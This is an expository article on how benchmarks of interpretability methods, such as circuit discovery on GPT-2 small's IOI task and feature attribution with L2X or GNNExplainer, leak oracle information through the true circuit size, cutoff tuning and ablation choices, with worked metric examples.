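# Oracle information leaking into benchmarks of interpretability methods

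## What circuit and attribution benchmarks measure, and what counts as oracle information

Circuit discovery and feature attribution are two branches of interpretability research, which tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Circuit discovery searches inside the network for the parts that carry out a given task. Feature attribution scores the pieces of an input, such as words or pixels, by how much each one mattered for the output. Researchers test these methods on networks for which the correct answer is already known, and measure how well the method's answer matches it. Oracle information is anything about the correct answer that the method uses but a user wouldn't have when studying a network nobody understands yet. It can raise a method's score above what the user would get in practice.

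### One prompt, taken apart

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time.

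GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. All of them read from and write to a shared running sum called the residual stream, so a head can pass information directly to any head in a later layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of this computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. In the apple sentence, one head detects at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. A later head carries that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third head away from "John", and the third head copies "Mary" to the output. The connection from the first head to the second is an edge.

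To check that a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation with something uninformative, then see what the model does. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's value on a different prompt (a counterfactual input). Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave an apple to". These prompts keep the grammar but remove the repeated name that reveals the answer. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output.

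A feature attribution method would instead give each word in the same prompt a score, and we would expect "Mary" and the second "John" to score high. That expectation is a guess about the model, so attribution benchmarks usually plant a known answer. For instance, some researchers have tied the labels of training images to their backgrounds, so that a classifier has a known reason to rely on the backgrounds.

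### Where reference circuits come from

A circuit benchmark needs a reference circuit, and many benchmarks take theirs from human analysis of a real model. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, then took this and similar published circuits as "canonical" and asked whether an algorithm could tell which edges belonged to them. *IBCircuit* (2026) still follows this set-up, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the human IOI circuit "ground-truth".

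That word is too strong. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they ablated every head outside it. But when they searched for sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, they found some whose removal made the two behave very differently, so the circuit leaves out components the model can use. Their main analysis also did not intervene on the MLP blocks, yet the model fails the task without the MLPs after the first layer. One of the circuit's seven groups consists of backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. A discovery method that omits these backup heads scores lower, even though they do not normally do the job.

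Later work gives more concrete evidence of these gaps. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) split the IOI prompts by whether GPT-2 small answers them correctly. Under mean ablation, the human circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Adding 63 combinations of head and word position to the circuit raised error reproduction on a separate test set from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another common reference, a circuit that completes Python documentation strings. The human circuit matched the model's answers on 34.0% of held-out prompts, and circuits from three of the four automatic methods tested did slightly better on average.

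There is also little reason to expect two careful analyses to produce the same circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a sweep over defensible analysis choices, which produced circuits with a mean Jaccard overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.14. That is far above chance, but it means that a reference circuit of this kind depends partly on who drew it and how. A score against a human-drawn circuit therefore measures agreement with earlier analysts, who may well be mostly right.

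The alternative is to build a model from a known circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiler traces the program into a graph and works out which values each step can take. It turns the step "is this token an x?" into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, assigns both to layers, and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. The reference circuit is exact because no other component contributes to the computation.

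Compiled models are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on them as a "minimum bar". They also tried compressing the models into fewer dimensions to make them more natural. A compressed sorting model stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was around 0.8), apparently because it encoded one variable differently. After a change like this, the program no longer describes exactly how the model works.

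Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, went for a middle way and trained networks to follow a circuit chosen in advance. Their collection has 86 small transformers: 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The training starts from a method called interchange intervention training. One matches each node $V^H$ of the high-level program $M^H$ to components $\Pi(V^H)$ of the network $M^L$, picks a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and runs both on $b$ while giving the matched parts the values they would have on $s$. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs:

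$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H,b,s,V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\big)$$

This leaves a hole. Components without a counterpart in the program never undergo a swap, so the network can hide part of the calculation in them. Gupta and colleagues' strict version swaps those components too, and penalises any departure from the correct output $y_b$:

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L,b,s,V^L)\big)$$

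where $V^L$ is an unmatched component. A further term keeps the ordinary, undisturbed output correct.

The check that followed was fairly convincing. Swapping components outside the circuit often changed the output in networks trained without the strict term, but had little effect in networks trained with it. The same held under mean ablation. Some outside components did matter under zero ablation, which Gupta and colleagues say "may indicate" that the circuits are not entirely true, though they add that many researchers distrust zero ablation. The strict term also lets an outside component contribute a constant.

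InterpBench's evaluator keeps or removes whole nodes. Geng and colleagues warn that copying the listed edges into an edge-level evaluator can drop contributions that the node-level evaluator preserves, so they kept every outgoing connection of each retained node and checked that the outputs still matched. These references are therefore close to exact for small models with one task each, provided that the ablation resembles the one used in training and the conversion to edges is sound.

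### Scoring and cutoff

Most circuit discovery methods score components and apply a cutoff that turns the scores into a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) keeps these steps separate. It uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its counterfactual value, which scores every edge without determining how many to keep. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, combines the steps. It works from the output back towards the input, removes one edge at a time, and makes the removal permanent if the model's output distribution shifts by less than a threshold $\tau$. Changing $\tau$ requires a new run, and each removal affects whether later edges are kept.

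Separating the jobs matters because changing only the cutoffs can reorder the methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) compared several methods using a curve over circuits of ten fixed sizes, then repeated the comparison with a cutoff at every distinct edge score for the methods that produce such scores. ACDC moved to first place by median, and another method fell from just above a third to below it.

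### The measures

Suppose a network has 400 edges, of which 20 belong to the reference circuit, and a method selects 25 edges, 15 of them correct. Then there are 15 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP) and 5 false negatives (FN), and

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = 0.75,$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} \approx 0.67.$$

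Recall alone is a weak measure of how well a method finds a circuit, because it cannot fall as the circuit grows. This limitation applies to figures like those in *S^3martCirc*, which give the percentage of the human IOI circuit that each method recovers at 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes.

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) comes from causal discovery, the field that infers cause-and-effect graphs from data. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) defines it as the number of deletions, additions or flips that turn one graph into the other. In a transformer the order of computation fixes the direction of every edge, so no flips can occur, and

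$$SHD = FP + FN,$$

which is 15 in the example. The total hides which kind of error dominates. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, split it up for three methods on InterpBench and found that missed edges made up 72% to 81% of the errors.

Those measures need a selected set. AUROC needs only the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge $e$ scores above a randomly chosen false edge $e'$, with ties counting half:

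$$AUROC = P(s_e > s_{e'}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_e = s_{e'}).$$

Equivalently, AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, where TN counts the false edges that the method leaves out. A random ranking gets 0.5. *MIB* (2025), a broad benchmark of interpretability methods, reports AUROC for an IOI model with a trained-in circuit. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable circuit. In the example, if 20 false edges rank first and the 20 true edges come next, each true edge still outranks 360 of the 380 false ones. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a circuit made of the top 20 edges contains no true edges.

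Faithfulness is a different sort of measure, since it involves no reference circuit. It compares the circuit $C$, with everything outside it ablated, to the full model $M$. Wang and colleagues used the absolute difference $|F(M)-F(C)|$, where $F$ is the average gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and the wrong name. For the IOI circuit this was 0.46 against a full-model value of 3.56. Zhang and colleagues use a normalised form,

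$$\frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m_M - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the average task score and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the model. Values above 1 do occur, and they mean that the circuit outdoes the model it is supposed to explain. Geng and colleagues compare whole output distributions instead, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

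$$F_a(C) = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{C,a}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The subscript $a$ stands for the type of ablation, and the value depends on it.

Faithfulness is an attractive but imperfect guide for choosing a circuit, because a user can compute it on any model. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method in four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on faithfulness reproduced the model's answers less well on held-out prompts. Faithfulness also depends on the unit of ablation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), many evaluations keep all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge, which makes an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

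### A test for oracle information

When a benchmark compares a method's output with a reference circuit, an input to the method is a leak if a user would not have that information about a model whose mechanism nobody knows. The table applies this test to six inputs that occur in practice. Whether an input counts as a leak often depends on the purpose of the experiment.

| Input | What the user of an unstudied model has | Legitimate purpose | Leak |
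|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | At most a budget of their own choosing | Comparing methods at equal size | Presenting the result as unaided discovery |
| Cutoff | A default, or a rule based on faithfulness | Sweeping all cutoffs to judge the ranking | Picking the cutoff that best matches the reference |
| True label | Labels for old test data, none for new inputs | Investigating known mistakes | Explaining a new prediction with its label in hand |
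| Location in the network | The architecture only | Asking what a given component does | Taking credit for finding the place |
| The evaluator's ablation | A free choice among several | Asking which parts suffice under a stated ablation | Fitting the choice to how the benchmark model came about |
| Published answer | Nothing | Summarising what is known | Counting recall as discovery |

Whether a benchmark should reveal the reference circuit's size depends on the benchmark's purpose. Geng and colleagues gave every method the exact size, which is 963 edges for IOI. They were testing whether faithfulness can be used to choose between two circuits, and a larger circuit tends to preserve more behaviour, so using the same size was a good experimental control. But nobody studying a new model would know the size in advance, so the same runs would be poor evidence that a method can find the IOI circuit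 on its own.

A cutoff uses no oracle information if it can be chosen without the reference. For two of their methods, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest circuit whose normalised faithfulness on validation prompts reached 0.85, a rule anyone can apply to any model. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 against the reference does use oracle information, even if the two thresholds happen to coincide.

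Facts about a circuit's location range from harmless to decisive. Yin and colleagues' method forbids edges from later layers to earlier ones. The correct circuit has no such edges, but neither does any other transformer circuit, so the user can infer this constraint from the architecture. In contrast, someone had to analyze GPT-2 small to learn that its name-copying heads are in the last few layers.

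The ablation is the least obvious of the six because it looks like a neutral setting. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on two Tracr models with their standard replacement values, but recovered one of the circuits perfectly, at any positive threshold, when they patched with zeros instead. A researcher who knows that a compiler produced the model and left its unused parts at zero has a reason to try zeros, but one studying an unknown model doesn't, or at least can't tell that zeros are the right choice.

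The published answer matters most when the method is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the roles of the heads and the indices it takes to be "canonical". The response credits the work to Anthropic, although the paper came from Redwood Research and Berkeley. This error is consistent with GPT-5 recalling the circuit from memory.

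The correct answer to a task resembles the true label in the table, but whether it counts as oracle information depends on what the user is asking. Zhang and colleagues define a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. On that definition, someone who asks how GPT-2 small does IOI has already specified that "Mary" is correct. A method that uses the gap between "Mary" and "John" as its objective gets the correct answer from the question, and that answer doesn't reveal which heads are involved. By contrast, a user who asks why a classifier gave a particular answer on a new input has the model's prediction but no label, so an attribution method that receives the label has information the user could not supply.

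### Wrong references and overfitted prompts

Two other faults can distort the same scores, and the remedies differ. One is a wrong reference circuit, which can lower the score of a method that has found something real. For example, Zhang and colleagues used extra heads to recover the model's errors, and a method that returned those heads would lose precision against the 26-head circuit. Withholding information from the method doesn't fix this. Benchmark designers need to correct the reference circuit or use a model built to contain a known circuit.

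A method overfits when it relies on quirks of the prompts it saw, and the usual remedy is to test it on new ones. Geng and colleagues do this properly, with separate prompts for discovery, validation and testing. However, their methods still receive the exact size of the reference circuit. New prompts would not change this, because the reference circuit has 963 edges regardless of the prompts.

The faults can also combine. If someone tunes a cutoff against an incomplete reference, the tuned method will tend to leave out what the analysts left out, which raises its score but makes its account of the model worse.

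## Telling the method how large the true circuit is

A benchmark that gives a method the size of the true circuit leaks part of the answer, because deciding how many edges to keep is a large part of finding a circuit. This leak is easy to overlook because the size is a single number that doesn't reveal any particular component, and the method still has to work out which edges belong.

### What the size does to the score

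Suppose a model has 100 edges, 10 of which belong to the reference circuit. A method scores all 100 and ranks the true edges 1 to 6, 8, 11, 15 and 30. If the method keeps the top 10, it includes seven true edges and three false ones, and misses the other three true edges. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70.

They always coincide when the method keeps as many edges as the reference has. Let $K$ be the size of the reference circuit and $k$ the number of edges kept. Then

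$$FP = k - TP, \qquad FN = K - TP, \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{k + K}.$$

When $k = K$, each wrong edge the method selects takes the place of a right one, so false positives equal false negatives. Precision, recall and F1 then all equal $TP/K$, and SHD equals $2(K - TP)$, so all four metrics carry the same information. Because the method cannot select too many or too few edges, its score does not show whether it would have chosen a sensible number on its own.

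The table shows how the same ranking performs when the method has to choose the circuit size itself, along with three circuits that use no ranking.

| Edges kept | True edges among them | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6 |
| Top 10 (true size) | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 6 |
| Top 25 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 17 |
| 10 at random (expected) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18 |
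| All 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 90 |
| None | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 |

The oracle gap is a method's score with a piece of oracle information minus its score without it. When the information is the circuit's size, the gap depends on how badly the method would have chosen the size itself. Here it is 0.13 for a method that would have stopped at 4 edges and 0.19 for one that would have continued to 25. The gap can also be negative. A method that stopped at 8 edges would have seven true ones and an F1 of 0.78, so forcing it to keep 10 would lower its score.

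The random row shows what a method would score if it knew only the circuit's size. A random set of the right size has an expected F1 of $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of edges in the model, which is tiny for a sparse circuit. Most of the 0.70 in the example comes from the ranking. But in a small model whose reference circuit contains 40% of the edges, a random set of the right size would score 0.40 on average.

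The identity also helps in reading other people's tables. If precision equals recall in every row, the number of selected items very probably matched the number in the reference, and readers have reason to find out why.

### Edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning

EAP scores the edges before the circuit's size is set. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced the method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where they "sort these scores and keep the top k edges in a circuit". They give no rule for choosing $k$, but they don't take it from the reference circuit. They "report results for all k values" and compare the methods by AUROC. The references were human-drawn circuits for IOI, for Python documentation strings, and for a task of completing a date with a later year. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of the three.

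That comparison does not leak the circuit's size. It supports a claim about how well EAP ranks edges, but does not show which circuit a user would get, since a user has to pick one $k$. The leak occurs when someone else runs EAP with $k$ set to the size of the reference circuit, as Geng and colleagues did for their study of faithfulness, and a reader takes the result as how well EAP performs without being given the size.

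Edge Pruning is harder to classify, because a target for the size acts while the method is still working out which edges matter. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its normal activation with a replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together. One part of the loss keeps the model's output close to the original, and another pushes the share of removed edges, $s$, towards a target $t$:

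$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

At the end, the procedure rounds the masks to 0 or 1, choosing a threshold so that the number of surviving edges matches the average mask value. This step doesn't use the reference, so whether oracle information leaks in depends on where $t$ came from.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on two compiled Tracr models, one that computes the running fraction of x's and one that reverses a list, and reported "perfect reconstruction" of both circuits. They set the target to 0.92 for the first and 1.02 for the second. Because they had switched off the linear term for these runs, a target of 0.92 drives the edge masks towards removing exactly 92% of the edges, although separate masks on whole components can remove more. A target of 1.02 cannot be reached, since no circuit can lose more than all of its edges. The penalty therefore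 always favours removing more edges, and the circuit's size depends on how strongly the output part of the loss counteracts it.

The paper doesn't explain why the two programs got different targets. It says that for the list-reversing model "it was easy to end up not regularizing enough or overdoing it", and that more training steps together with an "aggressive" target solved the problem. Somebody judged that the early runs had kept too much or too little. If they judged by the known circuit, its size influenced the settings, but if they judged by whether the output survived, no oracle information was involved.

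The second possibility is quite plausible for a compiled model, where removing a true edge damages the output and removing an unused one changes nothing, so there is a natural place to stop. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered one Tracr circuit at any positive threshold once they patched with zeros, so recovery on such a model can be insensitive to the exact setting. Reporting a range of targets over which Edge Pruning's reconstruction stays perfect would have settled the matter. The experiment shows that Edge Pruning recovers each circuit at some setting, but not whether a user would have arrived at that setting, and the evidence for a leak is circumstantial.

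### L2X and the objection from INVASE

Feature attribution has a much clearer case. L2X trains one neural network to pick $k$ input features for each example, and a second to predict the original model's output from those features alone. Chen and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Learning to Explain* on four synthetic data sets where they knew which features mattered. One had two relevant features, two had four, and the last had five, though most of those five differed from example to example. For these tests, $k$ "is set to the number of true features".

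Choosing the right $k$ can improve the reported measure, the median rank of the true features, even though computing that rank doesn't need a cutoff. This is because L2X uses $k$ during training, when it makes $k$ random draws from the features according to their current scores and passes on only the features drawn. If $k$ is too small, the first network has to leave out a relevant feature. If $k$ is too large, the network can fill the extra places with noise features with little penalty, so training does less to push those features down the ranking.

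L2X beat the five other methods on two of the data sets and was among the best on the other two. Its competitors included LIME and SHAP, which estimate each feature's influence by altering the input many times, and whose rankings don't depend on training with a fixed number of features. So L2X had the true size, and the others may not have. The experiment used only the true $k$, so it can't show how much of L2X's lead comes from this. In film reviews, nobody knows the true number of relevant words, so Chen and colleagues had to choose $k$ as an ordinary user would, and they fixed it at 10 throughout.

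Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar offered *INVASE* (2019) as an alternative a year later. They objected to the fixed number of features rather than to the leak. Their method can find "feature subsets of a different size for each instance", and they call the inability to do this a "key limitation" of earlier methods. When the user has to supply the number, the explanation may list more features than the model needed, which Pranoy Panda's survey note on *INVASE* (2021) calls "over-explanation".

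Even if a fixed $k$ matches the average number of relevant features, it can cause errors when that number varies between examples. Suppose half the examples have three relevant features, half have five, and the method always keeps four. It must then include a false feature in every example with three and miss a true one in every example with five. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) lists commonly used synthetic test sets in which the number of relevant features differs between samples. To remove these errors, a benchmark would have to supply a separate size for every example, which is much more oracle information than one number.

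INVASE still needs a setting that governs how many features it selects. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) describes L2X as returning a predetermined number of features, while INVASE sets its number with a threshold. The number also depends on the strength of INVASE's penalty on selecting features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) tunes both methods, trying $k$ from 1 to 7 for L2X and seven penalty strengths for INVASE.

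The tuned values of $k$ on its three synthetic data sets were 4, 4 and 5. On the third, L2X found 81.0% of the important features, and 81.0% of the features it selected were important. These two percentages are equal when the number of features selected matches the true number, but here the match came from tuning, not from an instruction to use the true size. Equal precision and recall are therefore a reason to ask how the size was chosen, but they don't prove a leak, because tuning that doesn't use the true features could produce the same $k$.

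A benchmark can also run a method without telling it the true size. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) does this with L2X because "k is often unknown a priori". It runs L2X at every possible size $k$ and adds up the selections, so features picked at many sizes get a high weight and the result is a full ranking. L2X often did badly in this benchmark, but the results don't show how much the missing size contributed, because the benchmark also limited training to 1,000 samples, against a million for the original L2X. The paper attributes the poor performance to the smaller training set.

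### Graph explainers

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, or whole graphs, by passing information between neighbouring nodes. An explainer for such a network looks for the small subgraph that accounts for a prediction, a task closely related to circuit discovery. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced an influential method and a set of tests that later work reused. In one test, the graph consists of 300 randomly connected nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The network has to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside one, and the house is the reference explanation.

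GNNExplainer has a setting, $K_M$, that limits the size of the subgraph. The paper reports that $K_M$ was set to "the size of ground truth" in the synthetic tests and to 10 for the real data, which had no ground truth.

This probably isn't a leak into the main result. Accuracy is computed by treating the edges of the house as labels and GNNExplainer's edge weights as predictions, which doesn't require a subgraph of a particular size. The weights come from an optimisation that penalises large explanations, and the strength of the penalty was the same in all experiments. As the paper describes the procedure, $K_M$ isn't used to produce the weights, and GNNExplainer's average lead of 17.1% over the alternatives doesn't appear to depend on it.

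The choice of $K_M$ does affect the example pictures. The paper uses these pictures of house-shaped and cycle-shaped subgraphs to argue that GNNExplainer identifies the shapes where other methods fail. But a picture with exactly as many elements as a house is more likely to look like one. With $K_M$ at 10, the same weights could have produced a house with several stray edges attached.

Later papers can also take the size from earlier ones. *GANExplainer* (2023) followed an earlier explainer called Gem in keeping the top $K$ edges, and "set K to the same value for each dataset as the Gem". This is sensible for comparability, but a reader who wants to know whether the reference influenced $K$ has to go back to the earlier work, and there are more papers to trace through each time a benchmark is reused.

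The true size in these graphs may also differ from the size of the part the network uses. Himmelhuber et al. (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that smaller parts of the house, such as its triangular top or its square base, also led to the correct prediction for several types of node, with similarly low uncertainty. The house has six edges and the triangle three, so a method that returns just the triangle has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.67. If the benchmark requires six edges, the method has to add three more, and if those complete the house, its F1 rises to 1.00. The improvement comes from the required size, which reflects the designers' choice of the whole house, and the method's account of the network is no better than before.

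### Scoring a circuit with no edges

A reported score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial answer would score. The InterpBench results of Yin and colleagues are an example. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components by linear regression, with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. They compare it with EAP, which uses the gradient at one point, and with EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients over several points between the normal and the counterfactual activation.

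The 16 synthetic models in the comparison have very small reference circuits. Nine of the circuits have two edges, the largest have eight, and together they have 53. An empty circuit has no false positives and misses every reference edge, so its SHD equals the number of edges in the reference, which averages 3.31. The table compares this with the results for the three methods, calculated from the per-case figures that Yin and colleagues published.

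| Circuit | Mean SHD | Edges kept, all 16 cases | True edges among them | Pooled F1 | Cases better / tied / worse than no edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 3.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | – |
| EAP | 3.08 | 31 | 17 | 0.41 | 9 / 3 / 4 |
| CircuitLasso-linear | 2.35 | 30 | 23 | 0.55 | 11 / 2 / 3 |
| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 35 | 27 | 0.60 | 13 / 1 / 2 |

On this benchmark, an empty circuit has a mean error of only about three edges. EAP improves on that by less than a quarter of an edge per case, EAP-IG by 1.13 edges, and CircuitLasso-linear by 0.96. Yin and colleagues describe EAP-IG and CircuitLasso-linear as comparable in accuracy, and that roughly holds when they are measured against the empty circuit, because CircuitLasso-linear achieves about 85% of EAP-IG's improvement and the two have identical SHD in 11 of the 16 cases.

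The empty circuit was also a realistic baseline, since some of the methods returned it. EAP kept no edges in three of the cases with two-edge references, and CircuitLasso-linear kept none in two of them. In another case, with three true edges, the published error counts imply that CircuitLasso-linear returned an empty circuit too, although the reported SHD is a third of an edge higher than an empty circuit would have. All three methods did worse than the empty circuit on one of the models with eight true edges, with SHDs between 11 and 13.

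SHD rewards this kind of caution. Adding an edge that has probability $p$ of being true changes the expected SHD by $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, so the addition pays off only if the edge is more likely true than false. F1 is more lenient. From the formula above, an extra edge raises the expected F1 whenever

$$p > \frac{TP}{k+K} = \frac{F1}{2}.$$

To improve its F1, a method whose F1 is currently 0.60 should add any edge with more than a 30% chance of being true, but to improve its SHD it should add only edges with at least a 50% chance. This is why the pooled F1 in the table separates EAP from the empty circuit much more clearly than the mean SHD does.

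The error counts show that the methods did not receive the true circuit size. If a method kept as many edges as the true circuit has, its false positives would equal its false negatives. CircuitLasso-linear averaged 0.44 false positives and 1.90 false negatives per case, and the other two methods also missed far more edges than they wrongly included. In total, the methods kept 30 to 35 edges, while the references have 53. Yin and colleagues don't state how they turned scores into edges on this benchmark, so the source of the cutoff is unknown.

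Supplying the size could even have made the SHD worse. For each of the nine two-edge references, EAP-IG returned one edge, which was correct, giving an SHD of 1. If the benchmark had required two edges, the SHD would have been 0 when the second edge was correct and 2, the same as for an empty circuit, when it was wrong.

### What a comparison at equal size supports

Researchers have good reason to fix the size, because many measures of quality improve as an explanation grows, regardless of how well the method chose what to include. *GANExplainer*, for example, tests whether the network still makes the same prediction when given only the explanation. On one data set, GNNExplainer's success rate on this test rises from 0.20 to 0.94 as it is allowed to keep more edges, so explainers that keep different numbers of edges can't be compared this way. Even F1 has a mild form of the problem. In the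 100-edge example, keeping every edge scores 0.18, while keeping a random ten scores only 0.10.

Comparing methods at the same circuit size removes this advantage, so the comparison reflects the quality of the ranking. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods this way on IOI, using circuits that left out 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. With 200 example prompts, the divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Circuit size can't explain these differences, since it was the same for all three. The shared size also didn't have to come from a reference circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues describe it only as representative, and anyone can choose a size on that basis for a model that nobody has studied.

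If the methods are compared at the size of the reference circuit, the result supports a claim such as "with a budget of $K$ edges, method A includes more of the true ones than method B". This compares the two rankings fairly at that size, as long as both methods received the same number and used it in the same way. The L2X comparison doesn't meet that condition, because L2X was trained with the true $k$ and its competitors had no use for it.

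The same result doesn't support the claim that method A recovers the circuit, since part of the answer came from the benchmark. It also doesn't show that A would be more useful than B on a new model. Suppose method A produces the ranking from the 100-edge example and keeps 25 edges when it isn't given the circuit's size. Method B ranks the edges a little worse, with six true edges in its top ten, but without the size it keeps twelve edges, seven of them true. At the true size, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.60. Without the size, A's score drops to 0.51 while B's rises to 0.64, so B would be the better choice for an unstudied model.

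## Tuning the cutoff against the true circuit

Even when nobody tells a method how large the true circuit is, the same information can leak in through the choice of where to cut the list of scores. If researchers try many cutoffs and compare each result with the reference, the cutoff they choose reflects information that a user wouldn't have. This is most obvious when they report the F1 of the best cutoff. It is less obvious when they choose a separate cutoff for each task, because each reported circuit comes from a single ordinary run. It is hardest to notice when they draw a curve over all cutoffs and keep only the best points. In circuit discovery, the evidence that such tuning raises scores is mostly indirect. The direct measurements come from research on locating objects in images.

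### Reporting the best cutoff

In the ranking of 100 edges from the previous section, the ten true edges are at ranks 1 to 6, 8, 11, 15 and 30. Keeping the top 6 gives an F1 of 0.75, the top 8 gives 0.78, the top 11 gives 0.76, and larger circuits do worse. A researcher who reports the best cutoff therefore reports 0.78:

$$F1^{*} = \max_k \frac{2\,TP(k)}{k+K}.$$

This F1 of 0.78 is higher than the 0.70 that the method gets when it is given the true size. The best cutoff can never do worse than the true size, because the true size is one of the cutoffs tried. Finding it also takes more oracle information, since one has to know which edges are true and not just how many there are. For a method that would have kept 25 edges on its own, with an F1 of 0.51, the oracle gap is 0.27. The 0.78 is still useful if the researcher presents it as the highest F1 that a single cutoff could get from this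 ranking.

Chance adds to the inflation, because measured scores vary with the sample of prompts and, for methods that train a mask, with the random seed. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good settings and reports the highest score, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the reported score is on average about $1.87 \times 0.03 \approx 0.056$ too high. The excess would be about 0.035 with 5 settings and 0.075 with 100.

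Neighbouring cutoffs don't have independent noise, however. The top 8 and the top 9 edges have eight edges in common, so a sample of prompts that distorts one score will distort the other in much the same way. If the noise of any two settings has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is

$$c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $c_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. At $\rho = 0.9$, the excess for 20 settings falls from 0.056 to 0.018. Separate training runs with different penalties or seeds are closer to the independent case.

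A cutoff can also fall in the middle of a group of components with equal scores. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) selects the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each of two versions of a model. The two sets overlapped heavily under a fixed rule for ties, but much less under random tie-breaking. The experiment has no reference circuit, but in a benchmark that has one, breaking ties by components' positions in the network can arbitrarily raise or lower the score at a given cutoff.

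### A different cutoff for each task

Noise inflates the average score more when the cutoff is chosen separately for each task than when one cutoff is chosen for all of them. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and someone picks the best of 20 equally good settings on each, with the same independent noise as before. The excess is then 0.056 on every task and on average. If they instead picked one setting for all five tasks by its average score, the noise would partly cancel, and the excess would be about 0.025. Tasks may also really need different cutoffs, in which case the per-task choice supplies information that no fixed default could.

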